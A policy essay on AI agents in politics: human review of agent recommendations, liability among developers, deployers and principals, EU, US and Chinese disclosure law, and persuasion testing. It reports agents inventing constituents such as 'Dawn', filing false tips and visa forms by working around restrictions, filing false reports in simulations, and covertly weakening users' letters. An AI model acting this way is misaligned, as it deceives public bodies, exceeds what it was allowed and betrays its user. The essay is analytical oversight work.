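Fast approvals and a low rejection rate are warning signs that an official isn't properly reviewing an agent's recommendations, but the agent may simply be good. A better measure is how many of the agent's mistakes the official catches. To find out, a second official could decide 200 of the same cases from the original files, without seeing the agent's recommendations. Suppose this reveals 16 recommendations that were clearly wrong. If the first official had corrected 12 of them, her review is working, but if she had corrected only one, she is mostly approving whatever the agent recommends.

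An office can also test its reviewers by planting flawed recommendations among the real ones and withdrawing any the reviewers approve before they take effect. Airport managers test security staff in a similar way, with images of fake weapons. Reviewers may be more careful if they know about the tests, which is useful as long as the tests continue.

The working conditions matter as much as the scores. A reviewer needs the original file, because a summary can leave out a fact that would have changed her mind. She also needs the authority to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a two-page explanation to her manager, she will approve too much. In difficult cases, she should record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Afterwards, she should be able to give the main reason for the decision and the best objection to it without reading out the agent's text.

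Reviewing 400 cases properly, at 15 minutes each, takes 100 hours instead of four, which may wipe out the savings that led the office to buy the agent. Offices could focus review where mistakes hurt people most. A benefits office, for example, could let an agent approve straightforward claims, with staff checking a random sample for errors and fraud, but require a person to decide every refusal.

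## Assigning responsibility for what an agent does

A government office that uses an agent can name the official responsible for each decision. When an agent outside government influences politics, several parties may have contributed to what it did, and each can blame the others.

### One letter and four parties

Suppose a council plans yearly safety inspections of rented flats, and a landlords' association wants to stop them. The association hires a campaign firm to show the council that tenants object too. The firm uses an agent that runs on a large developer's model. The agent finds no tenants who object, so it invents a mother of two called "Dawn" and tells her story, in her name, on a town forum and in a letter to the council.

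| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How often its models work around obstacles, but probably nothing about this campaign | Train the model to stop and report failure |
| Campaign firm, which deployed the agent | The agent's instructions, tools and records | Have a person approve each submission |
| Landlords' association, the principal | The goal, and that no tenant had come forward | Forbid invented supporters and read the drafts |
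| Forum, the platform | When the account opened and how it behaved, but not who paid | Ask for proof that Dawn was a real person |

No person decided to invent the tenant Dawn. The developer could have reduced the risk for all its customers, but it couldn't see this letter. The association never read the letter, though it could have spotted the lie immediately. The campaign firm had both the records and an easy way to stop the submission, so it is the best place to start assigning responsibility. If the association had asked for invented tenants, it would deserve at least as much blame as the firm.

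### The false tip and the visa forms

Agents have already sent false information to public bodies without anyone telling them to. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The tip ended up in the website's spam and never reached the police.

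Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published a report two days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's anger at hearing nothing for months. The department said in its statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The public learned of the May forms more than four months later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In September, OpenAI also disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning"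 behaviour by its models.

Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task, and considers their real-world impact minimal. The Philadelphia tip does seem to have had minimal impact, but that is because a spam filter caught it. Otherwise, it could have wasted days of a detective's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

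Anthropic was the developer, deployer and principal in the Philadelphia case, so it was clear whose agent it was. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cross reports that a White House task force created days earlier then demanded that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional".

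Faster disclosure requires two deadlines, one for finding an incident and one for reporting it, because the 81 days include the time Anthropic took to do both with the tip. A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident rewards companies that don't look. A principle could require deployers to check their agents' submissions to public bodies every week, for example, and to notify the body within three days of finding a false one.

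### If the principal answers for everything

Under the simplest rule, the person or organization an agent acts for (its principal) is responsible for everything the agent does. This gives principals a reason to choose agents carefully, write narrow instructions and read what goes out in their name.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view of businesses. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson warned against punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool merely because other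 people could use it to deceive. The two positions are consistent if responsibility belongs to whoever deploys the tool.

On that view, the campaign firm could not blame its software for Dawn. But the FTC's powers concern commerce, so they are a poor fit for a political party or a volunteer group that runs its own agent.

The rule works badly when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a resident asks her AI assistant to object to a tram line, and it files thirty objections under invented names. She had no reason to expect this and may be unable to pay for the council's wasted time. If a human representative had done this, she could often have disowned the act, leaving the representative responsible. Software has no money and cannot be punished, so excusing her leaves the council with nobody to pursue unless the deployer or developer is also responsible.

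### Liability that depends on fault

Under fault-based liability, a party pays damages only if someone proves that it behaved badly, usually by failing to take reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to take the precautions a court would expect and to keep evidence that they did.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is a higher bar than carelessness, since it generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley argues that agents are products, so people who make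 them recklessly should pay for the damage.

Because the bill is aimed at hacking and anyone can fill in a public form, it would probably not cover Dawn's letter or the Philadelphia tip. To address political influence, the bill would also need to cover false submissions to public bodies.

Fault is also hard for outsiders to prove. A council that receives a false letter can't inspect how a developer trained its model. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, calls this an "impossible burden" on victims. At a Senate hearing on the national security risks of hacking by AI agents, the law professor Paul Ohm raised a further problem in criminal law, which is that some offences require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that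 experts doubt existing American law covers agents that go rogue.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden by making companies produce the evidence. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A House proposal, the CLAIM Act, would instead make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

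### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ohm urged Congress to apply this rule to AI developers.

An invented example shows how the incentives differ. Suppose one in 1,000 of a firm's submissions is false, and each false one costs a council £800 to investigate. The average cost to the council is

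£800 ÷ 1,000 = 80p per submission.

If a human check costs 50p and catches nearly every false submission, skipping it is careless, and the firm should be liable under both a fault rule and strict liability. If the check costs £1, skipping it is arguably reasonable, so the council would bear the 80p under a fault rule. Under strict liability, the firm would pay it, and the higher cost per submission would give the firm a reason to send fewer. That is an advantage when the number of submissions itself burdens public bodies.

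The example works because the council can add up its staff's time. If letters like Dawn's lead the council to drop the inspections, nobody can say how much residents lose, so a fixed penalty for each false identity would be more practical than damages.

Strict liability for political claims would also make companies too cautious. A developer that had to pay for every false statement about a candidate might block political questions altogether. Since 1964, the US Supreme Court has required public officials who sue for defamation to prove serious fault, to protect open debate. Strict liability is easier to defend for an act such as filing a letter under an invented name, because a court can establish that it happened without ruling on anyone's opinions. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cover only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

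Strict liability is hard to apply to an open model run abroad. Someone can download the model, run it on private computers in another country and use it to pose as forty invented residents of an American town. The developer can't see this or switch the model off, and the operator is beyond the reach of an American court. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill to apply product liability law to AI, would make foreign developers appoint a legal representative in the United States before offering a system there, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. This requirement would cover companies that want American customers but do little about an operator in hiding.

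### Dividing the duties

A fourth approach gives each party a duty that matches what it can see and control. The developer tests how its models behave when they can't finish a task, the deployer keeps records and controls submissions, the principal gives honest instructions, and the platform investigates credible complaints. This works better when an operator abroad runs an open model, because the platform can often be held responsible even when the operator can't.

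Shared duties leave gaps when each party assumes that another has acted. In security tests that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the company told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise. Contracts can also create gaps. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use them to push liability onto smaller companies that can barely test or fix the model.

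One remedy is to let the injured party recover full compensation from one company, which can then claim a share from the others responsible. For false submissions to public bodies, that company should usually be the deployer, and the injured party should not have to prove it was at fault. The deployer could then recover money from the developer if the model failed to follow a clear instruction, and from the principal if they asked the agent to deceive. A resident using an ordinary assistant would be liable only for what she knowingly approved.

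The public body still has to identify the deployer. A US House bill would have NIST, the national standards agency, write standards to help companies identify agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them", according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

A platform's duty to act on complaints can backfire. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents that competed, for example to promote products on social media, and could report rivals for breaking the rules. The researchers made half the agents behave badly. When any report led to the target's removal, these agents filed false reports, and in two of the three settings well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. Some of the bad agents had been made so only by training on unrelated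 material, such as bad medical advice, and nobody had told them to abuse the reporting system.

Ye and Steinhardt got better results by scoring each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best system removed bad agents at the same rate but wrongly removed half as many good ones. The users in these simulations were also software, and real forums have a different mix of members. Even so, a law that punished platforms for ignoring complaints, but not for removing innocent people, would give campaigns an easy way to silence opponents.

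Compensation can also be separated from blame. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept safeguards such as outside audits, and funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. Immunity rewards companies for taking precautions, but it leaves a council without compensation if an audited agent still floods it with false letters. A fund pays quickly but gives companies little reason to be careful unless those with worse records contribute more.

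### Firms that coordinate supporters' posts

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person approves each message. In cyborg propaganda, supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts, and Kunst and colleagues argue that this approval lets the software's work pass legally as the supporters' own speech. Each supporter can say that she only exercised her right to speak, and the platform identifies her as a verified citizen. The firm that supplies the messages can say that it posted nothing.

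A firm that helps customers coordinate their supporters may do a great deal itself. Greenfly, for example, advertises that customers can "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". Kunst and colleagues describe an "autopilot" mode, in which AI identifies divisive issues and drafts instructions to supporters with little human involvement. Some systems reward users for supplying data about friends and neighbours who never agreed to take part.

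Kunst and colleagues propose treating these firms as political action committees, which would make the firms report their funding and spending. Firms would then have a reason to know their customers. But American committee rules apply to money spent on elections, and the opening example from Kunst and colleagues is a campaign about a tax bill. Spending reports also appear long after the posts, and most readers never look at the reports.

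The proposal may also target the wrong company. A vendor that sells the same software to every party is in some ways like a printer, and the customer who orders the campaign is more like the author. A drafter could require the customer to register and put its name on the posts, while the vendor keeps records of its customers and their instructions. If the vendor's software chose the issue, the vendor should share the customer's duties.

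Neither version could be enforced against a vendor in a country that refuses to cooperate. Kunst and colleagues suggest giving researchers access to platform data and setting international risk standards that penalise platforms for amplifying coordinated content. The standards would have to distinguish secretly directed campaigns from ordinary organising, or platforms would have a reason to bury posts by unions and churches.

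### What an agent owes its user

An agent can harm the person it works for, as well as a council or the public. Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the interests of the people they act for ahead of their own. In August 2026, Stanford HAI, a university research institute, called for imposing this duty on the developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare. The institute warned that companies may steer agents to serve the companies' own interests, and that no rule requires them to disclose these conflicts of interest.

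Politics creates similar conflicts. Suppose a resident asks her assistant to help her oppose a data centre that the assistant's developer plans to use. The assistant could write a polite, accurate letter that leaves out her best argument, about the water supply, and she would probably never notice. A tester could look for this by requesting letters for and against the developer's interests and comparing their quality, as in the paired tests for party bias.

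Personal data makes disloyalty more tempting. Stanford HAI points out that an agent with access to a user's messages and accounts can infer financial distress or immigration status that the user never disclosed. A loyal agent could use this information to find the user a benefit they qualify for, but loyalty would forbid its provider from passing it to a campaign looking for frightened voters.

Disclosure would help only partly. Under a statement the FTC proposed in July 2026, companies could shape what users expect by clearly disclosing a system's objectives, but could not bury the disclosure in the terms of service, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Telling the resident about the data centre would give her a reason to check the letter or use another assistant, but it wouldn't show her what the letter left out. A duty of loyalty would forbid the provider from weakening the letter.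 A regulator would have to enforce this duty, since the resident loses no money and would be unlikely to sue.

An agent's loyalty to its user needs limits, because an agent that cared only about its user's goals might invent Dawn. Lawyers must serve their clients but may not lie to a court, and an agent should likewise not deceive others on its user's behalf. Providers will also refuse some lawful requests. They should refuse openly, so that the user can go elsewhere, and never by quietly doing the work badly.

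It also has to be clear whom the agent serves. A campaign's chatbot works for the campaign, so it owes voters honesty but not loyalty. But when an agent writes in someone's name, it should be loyal to that person, whoever pays for the software. A campaign supplied the website tool that turned a Californian's message in support of blocking a merger into a request to drop the opposition, but the tool should have been loyal to her because the message would have gone out under her name.

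## Turning principles into law and checking compliance

A duty to be honest or loyal has little force until someone writes it as a rule that a court can apply. For example, one principle is that people should know when a machine addresses them about politics. A court couldn't apply it as written, because it doesn't specify who has to tell them, what counts as politics, or what the penalty is for not telling them.

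### From a principle to a clause

In the "Dawn" case, a landlords' association hired a campaign firm, whose agent invented the tenant. EU law places disclosure duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which decides how to use it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that commissions an advertising agency but doesn't control how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The association could therefore avoid these duties, although it paid for the campaign and stood to gain from it. A better clause would bind the firm, since it can add a notice to each message, and would require the notice to name the association.

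Laws can define "political" too narrowly or too broadly. The EU's category for AI systems meant to influence votes covers only elections and referendums, so it would not cover a letter to a council about inspecting flats. The EU's labelling rule for published text covers all "matters of public interest", which include storm warnings and some articles about diets. Its political advertising regulation falls between the two and covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process. A drafter could adapt this to "an election, a referendum or a decision pending before a public body".

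A minimum number of messages would spare small groups, but an operator can get round a limit that applies to each account. With a limit of 1,000 messages a month, forty accounts could each send 900 and reach

40 × 900 = 36,000 messages.

The law should therefore count all the accounts that work for one principal together. Since a single false letter can mislead a council, disclosure should start with the first message, and the threshold should apply only to burdensome duties such as keeping records.

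Some uses need an exemption. A resident who has an AI assistant polish her letter about a bus route, then reads and sends it, is speaking for herself. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about a candidate already knows that it is software. Translation and dictation tools also need an exemption, or people who write in a second language would have to label their messages when their neighbours don't.

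A regulator should not have to prove that a message changed a vote or that the sender meant to deceive. California's Bot Act requires an intent to mislead, which is hard to show when an agent chose the wording. A regulator can more easily collect messages and check them for the notice. If it checks 300 at random and finds the notice on all of them, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the messages lack it (3 ÷ 300). Deployers should also have to keep records of their agents' instructions and messages, and missing records should count against the deployer.

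The penalty has to allow for offenders who are never caught. Suppose a property company would gain £200,000 from a council decision, and a regulator detects one hidden campaign in 20. Hiding the campaign pays unless the fine exceeds

£200,000 ÷ 0.05 = £4 million.

The EU's maximum fine for breaking its transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A campaign firm with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore pay at most €15,000, which its client could treat as a business expense. The client should be liable too if it knew about the concealment.

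A first version of the clause might read: "Anyone who uses an AI system to send a message about an election, a referendum or a decision pending before a public body must state in the message, where the recipient will see it, that an AI system sent it and on whose behalf."

### Two loopholes and a repair

A campaign can avoid this clause by having a person press "post", because the software then only writes the message and doesn't send it. EU law has a similar gap. Its duty to disclose an interaction with AI doesn't cover output that a person has properly reviewed and sent. Published text also needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Kunst and colleagues warned that light editing might be enough to avoid the duty.

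The European Commission has since set a higher standard. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, and a cursory approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the duty to label applies again. A supporter who taps twice on her phone would not meet this standard, but she may not have to, because the law exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The exemption doesn't cover people acting on behalf of a professional deployer, so a court would have to decide whether a volunteer was acting for the campaign or for herself.

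The fix is to put a duty on whoever supplies the messages. Kunst and colleagues propose that a platform should have to register as a political committee if it meets three conditions: it writes or selects what users post, a central directive sets the timing and targeting, and a political actor pays it. A party that built its own app might not meet the third condition, because it would pay nobody, so drafters should drop that condition. The other two would still exclude a personal assistant, which writes text but takes its directions from the user.

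The second loophole is to run the agents from abroad. The EU's rules apply to foreign deployers who foresee people in the EU using their output, but an operator in a country that won't cooperate can ignore them. The clause therefore also needs to impose duties on companies and people that regulators can reach. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not deployers under the AI Act, and the European Commission merely encourages them to preserve labels.

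The repaired clause could read:

1. Anyone who uses an AI system to send a message about an election, a referendum or a decision pending before a public body must state in the message that an AI system sent it and on whose behalf. A private individual acting alone need not give her name.
2. Anyone who supplies such messages for other people to send as their own, under common direction, must put its name on each message.
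3. A person who uses AI to help with a message that she reads, approves and sends on her own initiative has no duty under this clause.
4. If an independent regulator gives a platform evidence that an account is breaking paragraph 1, the platform must label the account. It must suspend the account if the holder neither identifies the operator nor shows that a person runs it. The holder may appeal to a court.
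5. Nobody may pay someone else, at home or abroad, to break paragraphs 1 or 2.

This version would still not cover a foreign government that uses its own staff and a forum hosted abroad. It would also be hard to enforce on private messaging services, where a regulator would depend on recipients to report messages.

### European Union law in December 2026

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed several dates in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so older guides to the Act often contain outdated dates. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

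| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 | Main gap for political agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | In force since 2 February 2025 | Influence that causes no provable significant harm |
| Duty to disclose AI interactions and label some text | In force since 2 August 2026 | Messages that supporters post in a personal capacity |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems | Shows that AI made the content, but not who directed it |
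| High-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Influence on councils and regulators |
| Political advertising regulation | Mostly in force since October 2025 | Unpaid personal posts |
| European Democracy Shield | Policy plan from November 2025 | Creates no binding duties of its own |

Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour. The distortion must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that secretly argued against basic income might meet the first condition. But the eight-week experiment found a shift of about one percentage point, and it would be hard to show that any particular voter had suffered significant harm. European Partnership for Democracy's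 *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* criticises the Commission's guidance on the ban for giving no concrete election examples.

Article 50, on transparency, covers agents more directly. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets it as requiring agents to disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will meet people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever that is reasonably likely. A notice buried in the terms of service doesn't count. But the guidelines are not binding, and the article itself only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a court could reject the duty to disclose whom the agent is acting for. It is also unclear whether an agent that fills in a council's web form and never receives a reply is "interacting" with anyone.

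The high-risk category covers AI systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes in this category chatbots that campaign for a candidate and applications that match voters with parties. Discouraging people from voting also counts as influence. A tool that only drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver is outside the category. Connected agents count as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a firm couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a persuasive chatbot into parts that look harmless.

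The category depends on what the provider intends, which makes general assistants difficult to classify. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft as covering a general chatbot that has no safeguard against giving voting advice, but wants the Commission to state this clearly. Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (2026) reports that before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, but the rules themselves will start too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027.

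The EU's political advertising regulation requires advertisements to name their sponsor and the vote they concern. It also restricts targeting with personal data and bars sponsors from outside the EU during the three months before a vote. It doesn't treat opinions that people express in a personal capacity as advertising, so it probably doesn't apply to many volunteers who post AI-written messages for free. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply. That may encourage campaigns to use agents and volunteers, which the regulation covers least well.

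### American law and free speech

More than half of American states have passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Most are about fake images, audio or video of candidates, so they wouldn't cover an agent that writes letters as an invented tenant. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, also limits what states can prohibit.

California passed two such laws in 2024, and a federal judge struck both down in August 2025. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The other let people sue anyone who knowingly spread deceptive AI content about candidates around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged this second law. It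 exempted parody only if it carried a label, in lettering so large that it would have filled his screen.

The judge held that the second law restricted speech because of its content. Such a law is constitutional only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. California had a good reason to protect elections, but its law covered any deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's prospects, which includes much more than defamation. The judge thought California could rely more on people answering false speech with true speech. That remedy is weaker against forty false neighbours, because people can't answer a deception they haven't noticed, but a court could still use the same reasoning to strike down a broad ban on AI falsehoods.

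Rules that require speakers to disclose who they are have a better chance of surviving in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by companies but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement to disclose who paid for an advertisement. Yet in *McIntyre* (1995), it protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The repaired clause therefore lets private individuals withhold their names. Its fourth paragraph would still conflict with Section 230 unless Congress changed that law. Kunst and colleagues think registering coordination platforms is the most promising American approach, and they expect states to act sooner than the Federal Election Commission, which is deadlocked.

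A New Hampshire case shows the advantage of rules about where a message comes from. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for displaying a false caller number. A jury later acquitted him of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate. It was easier to prove where the calls came from than to prove a crime that depended on their message and purpose.

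State laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### China's rules

China has closed some of the gaps that remain in Europe and the United States. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid using algorithms to register fake accounts or produce fake likes, comments and shares, whether or not an election is near. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the government. Since January 2023, companies that offer tools for generating synthetic media have also had to verify their users' real identities. China's labelling rules followed in 2025.

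These rules would make it risky to run forty fake resident accounts from inside China, but they would also expose a real resident who criticised the government. They do little to restrain the state, which pays private companies for tools to monitor and steer opinion. A drafter can adopt the ban on fake accounts without the identity checks, and should also apply it to public bodies and their contractors.

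### Testing persuasion before release

Laws about messages apply only after someone has sent a message. Schroeder and colleagues also want leading AI companies to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress tests". Such a test could copy the experiments on conversation by comparing people who hear the model's arguments with a control group who don't.

The size of the test matters, because a company could pass by using too few people. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

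16 × (spread of answers ÷ smallest effect worth finding)².

If the standard deviation of answers is 25 points and the smallest effect that matters is two points, each group needs 16 × (25 ÷ 2)² = 2,500 people. With only 200 people in each group, the test would reliably detect only effects of about seven points or more. Also asking people for their opinions before the conversation reduces the number needed. A law that requires a test should therefore specify the smallest effect the test must detect.

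A model may persuade people by explaining things well, so a limit on persuasiveness alone would be a mistake. A more useful test would also measure the accuracy of the model's claims and whether it will pose as a voter, hide its sponsor or deny being an AI when asked to. Testers should repeat these requests late in long conversations and give the model the tools that real agents have. Anyone who retrains a freely available model to persuade should have to test it again, because the original developer's results no longer apply.

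AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is one of the most serious risks they should track. OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and said it would address persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, had no threshold for persuasion.

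European rules make these choices less important. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess for their most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have a legal duty to assess serious risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission press release (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, adds that a continuing breach can cost a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day.

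### Giving outsiders the evidence

Tests before release can't show what agents do on a platform afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms. They have been able to request public data since 2023 and non-public data through an official portal since October 2025. Kunst and colleagues cite evaluations showing that platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data. Researchers also have to specify what data they need before they can see what exists, so their requests may leave out evidence of coordination.

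Kunst and colleagues would fix this by defining a minimum set of data, including the timing of posts, the connections between accounts, and groups of similar messages. This data would help a researcher find forty accounts run by the same operator even if each post looked normal. It would also reveal who talks to whom in a real protest movement. Researchers should therefore work with pseudonymous data inside a secure system, and governments should not be able to use the data to identify protesters.

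Schroeder and colleagues propose combining such evidence through an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil society groups and international institutions that no single government would run. Members would agree on standards of evidence, share narrowly defined data in ways that protect privacy, and compare it with reports from journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial international body could investigate serious cross-border incidents and publish what it verified. National regulators would then decide whether to impose penalties.

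The observatory would need enough access to find campaigns that AI companies miss. It should also publish its mistakes and the cases where it found nothing, since reporting only successful detections would make the threat look larger than it is. Schroeder and colleagues do not specify how it would be funded. Drawing money from several governments and foundations, and appointing investigators for fixed terms, would make it harder for one funder to stop an inconvenient report.

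### Pledges, mandates and commercial pressure

Companies can agree on voluntary pledges quickly. In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. It covered audio, images and video, but not text, and had no penalties. The owners of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube signed it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch et al., 2026) reports a test in which those four platforms labelled only 36 of 59 AI-generated uploads. This suggests that companies' promises to detect and label AI content have not produced reliable labelling, although the test did not directly assess the accord.

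Companies can also leave voluntary codes, as Twitter, now X, did in May 2023 when it withdrew from the EU's code on disinformation. It could not withdraw from the Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for reasons that included misleading blue ticks on accounts and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Legal mandates have a better record of producing consequences than voluntary codes, but they work slowly. The decision against X came two years after the investigation opened, and several elections took place in that time.

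Schroeder and colleagues favour adding commercial pressure. Platforms could refuse to share advertising revenue from posts that malicious swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts or paying creators, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Regulators could have rule-breaking platforms removed from advertising markets or app stores.

Audited bot figures are the best place to start, because advertisers pay to reach people and would have their own reason to demand accuracy. Removing a platform from app stores is much more dangerous. Apple and Google control the main stores outside China, so a government could silence a platform by pressuring two companies. Removal should require a court's approval and be allowed only after smaller penalties have failed.

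### Keeping the rules out of partisan hands

Governments may use laws against political deception to punish their opponents. In 2010, US congressman Steve Driehaus complained to Ohio's elections commission under a state law banning false statements about candidates. His complaint concerned an anti-abortion group that planned billboards against him, which the billboard company refused to put up. Driehaus lost his seat anyway, and a federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016, more than five years after the election. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, and many of the early orders went to opposition politicians and critics of the government.

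A rule about AI could be easier to abuse, because an official can accuse a real movement of being a swarm of AI agents, and its members would struggle to prove otherwise. Schroeder and colleagues accept that governments could turn badly designed mandates against particular platforms. They are also wary of official AI agents that answer propaganda, because these agents could promote whoever is in power. They would allow them only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and a clear label on every message.

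The repaired clause avoids judging whether a message is true, but it also needs a regulator whose members serve fixed terms and are appointed with approval from more than one party. The regulator should publish its evidence and report its cases by political side, so a court can check whether it treats similar campaigns alike. In the weeks before a vote, the regulator should be able to order a label, but only a judge should be able to order a suspension.

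Governments should have to obey the same rules. Schroeder and colleagues would apply their safeguards to officeholders, parties, and the media and contractors linked to them. The EU requires disclosure when people interact with AI, but it exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime, subject to safeguards for people's rights. An AI agent that police use to pose as a member of a protest group might therefore not have to identify itself. A narrower exception would require a judge's warrant for a named investigation and forbid the agent from arguing for any political position.

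Parliament could also make the clause expire a year after each general election unless the new members renew it. A party that votes for it would then have to consider that its opponents may soon choose the regulator.
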